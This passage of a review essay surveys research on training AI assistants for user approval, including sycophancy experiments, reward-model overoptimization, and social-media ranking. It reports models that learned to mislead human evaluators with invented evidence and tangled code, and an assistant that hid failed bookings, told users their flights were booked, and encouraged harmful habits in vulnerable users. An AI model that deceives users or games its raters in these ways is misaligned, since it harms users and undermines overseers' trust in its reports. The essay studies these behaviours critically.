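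The accuracy figures come from the simulated user, while the satisfaction ratings come from discussions of policy questions that have no agreed answer. No participant compared a correct reply with an incorrect one, so the results do not show that users preferred false answers, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge.

Naveed and Fain also found no reliable difference in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in roughly 37 percent of discussions whichever version people used. The version may have affected how firmly people held their views. Confidence dropped after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent with the baseline, but the evidence for an overall effect on these drops was borderline after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. A drop in confidence is not obviously bad if it follows a good counterargument, for example about the four-day week.

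Naveed and Fain found that candour lowered satisfaction in the discussions. In the writing experiment, they also found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails, as graded by a separate language model that was not told which version had given the feedback. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

That result deserves some weight, but the test was undemanding. The objective version's effect on the final score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better than the baseline's, and the average email improved by only 0.30 points in all. The emails were short and simple. In this experiment, Naveed and Fain also instructed every version, including the hard-sycophantic one, to help people improve their writing, and allowed it to point out problems of clarity, grammar and tone. This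 probably made the four versions more alike than they were in the discussions. The outcome can differ in harder work. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions during a technical task.

### Tone and content

Perhaps people dislike a critical assistant because it is curt. If so, developers could train it to be more polite while keeping the criticism, and users would stop giving it lower ratings for being accurate.

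Naveed and Fain's experiment can't rule this out. They told the objective version to be respectful, but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. They told both sycophantic versions to be warm. The objective version fell furthest below the baseline on respect, by 0.78 points. Bad manners would explain that, but so would a general tendency to feel slighted by anyone who disagrees.

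In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated what a reply said from how warmly it was written. They wrote both the supportive and the critical replies in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, whether they wanted to make amends, how they rated the reply's quality, or whether they would come back. It mattered only for moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity, which agreement raised less in the warm style than in the neutral one. What the reply said about the user's conduct therefore had an effect of its own. But the critical replies in both styles told people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a more tactful reply, such as one that asked how the other person saw the situation.

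Ibrahim and colleagues held tone constant in a different way, by giving all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, format and conversational style. They had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and one that questioned their reasoning. Afterwards, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue with the affirming chatbot, compared with the third that an even split would give.

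Including a neutral chatbot makes the experiment more informative than a comparison between praise and criticism alone. The neutral chatbot didn't contradict anybody, so a dislike of contradiction can't explain why people rejected it. Those who chose the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they weren't mistaking agreement for expertise. Identical instructions don't guarantee an identical tone, though, because a model that has to support someone's views will probably sound friendlier. The remaining 45.4 percent of people chose one of the other two chatbots, a large minority for a company to overlook.

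Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on the psychological effects of sycophantic chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The third experiment separated validation of the user from the selection of facts. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who wants an assistant to be both popular and sound could therefore, in principle, keep the validation and balance the facts.

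Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate and more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Three of Ibrahim's team found this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which tested models instead of people. They put each question to an original model and to one trained to sound warmer, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Comparing each model's answers with and without the added belief separated the errors the belief caused from those the model made anyway.

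Warmth doesn't always please people, either. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sun and Wang varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and, separately, whether it shifted its position toward the user's. Shifting position raised trust when the chatbot was otherwise neutral and lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments. People seem to notice heavy flattery, but agreement without compliments is harder to spot and so less likely to lower a satisfaction score.

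The objection about manner is therefore partly right. Tone affects trust, and the candid version in Naveed and Fain's experiment may have lost points just for being blunt. But affirmation also wins approval when researchers hold the tone roughly constant. None of these experiments used the most promising design, in which a tactful critic works on questions with right answers and researchers measure both ratings and results in the same conversation.

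### Weeks of use

First impressions could wear off. For example, someone who enjoys being agreed with at first may be tired of it within a month. If so, a company would get a better signal by waiting for later ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters. They chose from topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so a chatbot's agreement could do real damage.

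In session after session, people found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it had no memory of previous conversations. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

Over the same weeks, the affirming chatbot's users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral chatbot's users were, averaging 5.51 and 5.70 respectively on a seven-point scale. The difference is small. If one user were picked at random from each group, the affirming chatbot's user would be the less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. This was also one of the exploratory measures, so the result needs to be replicated. Since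 the comparison is with the neutral group, the affirming chatbot may have lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to how users compared the chatbot with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. Among users of the affirming chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller this gap, the less satisfied users were with their social lives. The analysis can't establish that the smaller gap caused the dissatisfaction, since people who are disappointed in their friends may also warm to a chatbot.

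Over the three weeks, users rated the affirming chatbot higher in session after session, but on most measures their lives ended up about the same as those of the neutral chatbot's users. They spent as much time with other people, felt as well understood by them, were as humble about their own opinions, and were no more likely to think themselves better than average. All three chatbots had similar effects on emotional well-being.

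A smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, found a similar split between impressions and trust. After five consecutive days of friendly conversation with an AI, 52 people rated the technology as much more empathetic than they did after journaling (67.8 versus 51.6 on average). Their trust in chatbots was nearly the same in both conditions.

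*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments, which followed people for a month. The researchers wanted finer control than a prompt gives, so they used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They used it to vary by degrees the assistant's relationship-seeking, meaning roughly how far it behaves like someone who wants to be the user's friend.

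A moderate amount appealed to people most and created the most attachment, so a company that kept increasing it would eventually lose approval. Kirk and colleagues also borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the pull to have it again). Over the month, liking faded while signs of wanting persisted. Heavy use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

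This gives experimental support to the worry that people may come back to something without getting much from it. Kleinberg and colleagues could only model that worry, using the example of a bowl of potato chips. The result also favours satisfaction over engagement in one respect, because asking people about their enjoyment would have picked up the fading pleasure, while counting their return visits might not have.

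Some people act on what assistants tell them. Lee cites a Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44.1 percent had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8 percent said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Few of the consequences of such decisions will appear during a three-week experiment.

### Feeling helped and being helped

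People rate an assistant lower when they can see its mistakes. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reports two experiments in which physical robots differed in politeness and in whether they made mistakes. In both, people enjoyed, liked and trusted the polite and correct robot more than the others. In *Flattering to deceive*, one group answered factual questions with the help of a chatbot built to be sycophantic, and another used the standard version. The first group could check its chatbot's answers and came to trust it less. Ratings work reasonably well in cases like these, as they did for the printers and expense forms in usability tests.

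Learning is different, because a student who has just solved a problem with help can't easily tell whether they could solve the next one alone. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it with ordinary materials, a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version of the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but withhold the answer. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

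| Practice method | Practice score, compared with ordinary materials | Exam score, compared with ordinary materials | How students judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had done worse |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better |

Many students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answers. They did better during practice, when a satisfaction button would normally appear, and worse once they no longer had the chatbot. They were still too optimistic after the exam, even though it had just given them direct evidence of what they knew. Students with the tutor were also too optimistic, but their error was harmless.

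The plain chatbot harmed the students' interests, as measured by the exam, and the tutor protected them. A school that relied on practice scores would have considered both successful. The experiment also shows that the harm was avoidable, because both used the same model and differed only in their instructions and the teachers' notes. It can't show what would happen if students chose when to use a chatbot, or if they had a whole school year to notice their marks falling.

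Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

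For a task that would take 100 minutes unaided, this means they thought they had spent 80 minutes but had spent about 119. They were professionals judging work they knew well, on tasks with a clear end, and each had done about 15 tasks on average, some with AI and some without. The result closely resembles that of the 1991 what-if experiment, in which nearly everyone credited a planning tool with helping them, though it had helped only half.

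METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025 and a few programmers who already knew their code very well, so it doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. The programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect on their speed is less likely to be out of date, because it concerns people's sense of time. Programmers never do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for a model to finish may also feel shorter than working, or at least less tiring. Most of the programmers kept using the tool, and if waiting does feel that way, they had a good reason to like it even though it slowed them down. METR measured time, not effort, and a tired person may reasonably care more about effort.

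In February 2026 METR published an update on a larger follow-up experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which they most valued AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the comparison.

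## Experiments that train models on approval

Most of the chatbots in those experiments differed only in their instructions. Instructing a model to flatter people can show how flattery affects them, but not whether training a model on people's ratings would make it flatter them. To test that, researchers have to change what a model is trained on and compare its behavior before and after.

Training on approval can fail because the reward model mispredicts what raters like, so its score rises while raters become less happy. It can also fail with a perfect reward model if the raters approve of the wrong things. The earliest experiments measured the reward model's errors, and most later ones looked for the raters' errors.

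### Better summaries, then worse ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used about 65,000 comparisons by paid raters to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. About 61 percent of the time, raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posts' own writers had supplied. The rate was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

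The researchers then deliberately overtrained the model by gradually weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model, and asked raters to judge the results. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that raters would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

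Approval was still a better target than the usual alternative, an automatic score called ROUGE that counts words shared with a human-written summary. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

Drawing this curve in detail with human ratings is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold reward.

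They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by averaging ln(p_new / p_start), the quantity in the drift penalty, over the new model's answers. The distance d is the square root of that average. They found one formula for reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model stays as it is, writes n answers, and the reward model picks one:

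reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Roughly, α determines the early gains and β determines the decline. This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

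The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best-scoring of 60,000 answers is worse than the best-scoring of ten. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the results accurately.

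In the earlier example of picking the best-rated of ten versions, noise alone could not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model can then write answers far longer than is helpful.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The drift penalty acted like stopping early and produced no extra quality at any given distance, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They estimated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times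 during training would add β × d × ln k to the final quality.

Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 curve as its closest precursor but notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The values of α and β come from small GPT-3 models, so a developer can learn little from them about where the peak lies for a current model.

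A more basic limit is that the gold reward was itself a prediction of what raters like. If raters choose answers that only look right, the gold reward scores those answers highly, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve describes the gap between raters and a model of raters, and a company that closed that gap could still be training on the raters' mistakes.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such mistakes in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. The statistical model was right 71 percent of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as often as a large reward model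 trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. A reader of this analysis alone might reasonably expect training to produce an assistant that is mostly truthful and a bit too agreeable.

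Raters had more trouble when the falsehood was well argued. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that explained the error. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 percent of the time. It scored the persuasive answer higher 95 percent of the time when the correction had no explanation.

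Optimizing against this reward model had mixed results. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But over the course of its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The reward model selected more truthful answers when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthfulness, so it could evidently detect at least some of the flattery it otherwise rewarded.

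Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, should make a model more or less likely to agree with mistaken users. Under light training pressure, this depends on whether the starting model's agreeing answers to such users score higher on average than its corrections. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to make the model agree more.

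A small gap in scores can greatly change how often a model agrees with users' false beliefs. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 10 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that 62 percent of raters would prefer agreement. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/β), where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The model ends up agreeing 15 percent of the time at β = 1 and 94 percent of the time at β = 0.1. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, training at β = 0.1 would nearly eliminate agreement.

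In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their analysis would also explain the mixed results with Claude 2, because a reward model can favour agreement on some kinds of request and correction on others. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

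Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages must have contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models from five families at every available stage of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with any later training showed this behavior. If the objection named an alternative, most of those models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

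That is good evidence that the 2023 finding was not limited to a few early assistants. Some of the 2023 numbers are surely out of date, such as the 98 percent of questions on which Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake when challenged. The evidence that ratings in particular are the cause is weaker, because the later training includes imitation of good answers as well as preference training.

### Approval of wrong answers

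In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged the correctness of answers that a model gave before and after it was trained for approval. In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer. In the other, it wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests.

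For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: one based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. They had too few human judgements for the programming task, but they had noticed that people checking programs relied on a few easy tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

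| Task and training signal | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the rise wasn't due to less effort on their part. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues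 rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

These figures became a standard citation for the dangers of training on approval, but they now need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have detected correct answers, so the model could mainly learn to be persuasive.

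The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the reasoning must also have mattered.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluation. In the programming task they found a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. They also report that the original researchers defended the reward models' limited view as deliberate, arguing that people in a hurry don't check long documents either.

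That defence has some merit, but it changes what the experiment is about. The false-positive figures are still sound measurements of how people judged these models. They show what approval training can do when the reward can't depend on the facts, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training, where the reward often can. The repeated experiment supports approval as a target, since a reward model built from users' votes made the answers much more accurate once it was given the story.

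### Thumbs from simulated users

Users often can't see the facts that would let them judge an assistant, especially when it acts on their behalf. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. (Micah Carroll later co-wrote the critique above.)

The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. In each round, the assistant held thousands of short conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the assistant on the ratings with KTO, the method that needs no paired answers. They did this in four settings.

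| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to indulge | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing about an error | Hide failed bookings or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The conversation, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | Play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
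| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, the assistant tries to book it, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant tended to get a thumbs-down when it mentioned the error. Over the rounds of training, it stopped mentioning errors and began telling users that their flights were booked. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Lang and colleagues' theory includes a similar assistant that hides error messages, but here the behaviour emerged from training.

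Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The researchers also saw it in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the assistant learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company would have trouble noticing this change in behavior. If these users approved of sound advice half the time and of encouragement every time, switching to encouragement for them alone would raise the overall approval rate by one percentage point, which would look like a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the change either.

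One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other approach was to have a separate language model discard conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking setting it stopped the outright lies. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clear cases, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

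The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what pleased these users, and they concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. The experiments show what a model learns if users reward such behaviour, but not how many real users do. The researchers reply that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn it, and that iterating on real people in these settings would be costly and possibly unethical.

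The researchers' reply is strongest for the booking example, which doesn't depend on users being gullible. Almost anyone would be glad to hear that a flight is booked and would learn the truth only after rating the answer, so collecting ratings later would expose the lie. The 2 percent result depends more on the simulation, because the researchers had the vulnerable users' backgrounds written to imply gullibility. The effect persisted when they removed the explicit cue, but gullible people may be harder to identify in real life, and real users' ratings are certainly less consistent.

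### The cost of warmth

A company might skip ratings and train its assistant to adopt a manner it expects people to like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the first version of the warmth study mentioned earlier. They took replies from 1,617 real conversations, had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained each model to imitate the rewrites, without using raters or a reward model.

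The models trained to be warm had error rates on factual and medical questions that averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4 to 35 percent depending on the task. According to the researchers' summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), most models call it a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model began its answer by calling coughing "an interesting response".

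The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. The range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average and seems to describe the harder conditions.

As a control, the researchers trained some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone can't have caused the errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7 points. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a similar control result for GPT-4o, but notes that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

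These models weren't trained on approval, so the experiment can't show that approval training causes such errors. But it suggests that approval training could cause them if raters reward warmth and the model picks up other habits of warm writing, such as avoiding contradiction. Developers could easily miss these errors because, with one exception, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which don't include users who express sadness or false beliefs.

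## Social media feeds: what people engage with and what they say they want

A social media feed's ranking algorithm can fill the feed with posts that people react to but would rather not have seen. It doesn't write the posts, so it can't invent evidence or hide a failed booking as the trained chatbots did. Outside researchers can check for unwanted posts by copying what the algorithm picks for someone and asking that person about each post.

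### Two lists of ten tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalized timeline while covering the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two lists together and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and how the tweet affected the user's opinion of each side.

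Researchers already knew that angry tweets get more engagement, but an angry feed might only reflect the accounts a person follows. Comparing the algorithm's choices with a chronological list from the same accounts controls for this. The algorithm might also be giving people what they want. For example, someone may follow a columnist mainly for the angry posts but have no way to request only those. Asking users what they want to see tests this second explanation.

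The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones.

| What users reported | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
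| Authors' hostility toward their political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed. The results were similar when GPT-4 rather than readers labelled the tweets, so readers' biases probably don't explain the difference.

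With the algorithm, readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since platforms choose algorithms partly for their ability to bring people back.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Yet users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and by their own account it made the feed worse for political tweets.

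The audit covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than the average Twitter user. The chronological list also partly reflects the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. If those accounts post angrier material, the audit understates the algorithm's long-term effect.

### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. If a user said yes to eight tweets, was indifferent to six and said no to six, the new timeline would contain the eight plus two drawn at random from the six rated indifferent.

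This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's, and readers' own feelings changed in the same way. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

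Twitter's algorithm showed people somewhat more tweets from their political opponents than the chronological timeline did (16 percent of political tweets, compared with 11 percent). Ranking by stated preference would undo this increase and could leave people in more of an echo chamber. This ranking also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either political side, compared with the algorithm's timeline.

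The researchers avoided much of the problem with a small change to the method. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers, so they tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. In the example, the two extra tweets would be calm if any of the six were calm. This version greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

These results are exploratory. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. Those tweets may not have included a civil argument from the other side, even for a user who would have welcomed one. The researchers also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them.

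### Nineteen values

Asking people about every tweet is tiring, so another approach is to ask them once what matters to them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then measured which values made posts from accounts each user followed more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

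They compared rankings of the 19 values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Users' values correlated 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. Roughly, this means that for any two values, the one the user ranked higher would be more common in posts from followed accounts about 60 percent of the time. The algorithm would amplify it more than the other value about 45 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

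X amplified posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and societal security, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others. Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated this pattern across all users together, which limits what the −0.15 correlation can show. If most people rate caring highly and X demotes it for everyone, most people's correlations will be negative even if the algorithm has learned nothing about them personally.

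The researchers suspect that replies help explain the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. People generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). For replies, the correlation was slightly negative among Democrats (−0.07) and slightly positive among Republicans (0.06). People seem to like what they agree with and sometimes reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. At that maximum weight, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total score if all the other actions had been likes.

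This explanation fits the partisan difference in the results. The algorithm's choices were much further from Democrats' values (−0.23) than from Republicans' (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. It also fits a comment by X's former head of product, quoted by 404 Media, that ragebait fell sharply once X gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, though he didn't say whether feeds moved closer to users' values. The researchers' study was observational, so they call for an experiment to test the explanation. They had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the comparison depends on about 65 replies.

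Most engagement in the study matched what people said they valued. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the one in Stanford's news release about the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, which says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Some of the same researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users chose how much weight to give each value. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers too, although he speculated that many people care about seeing a variety of views.

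### What young adults want from the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia's *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found some support for that guess among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with such posts any more than with posts from low-quality sources.

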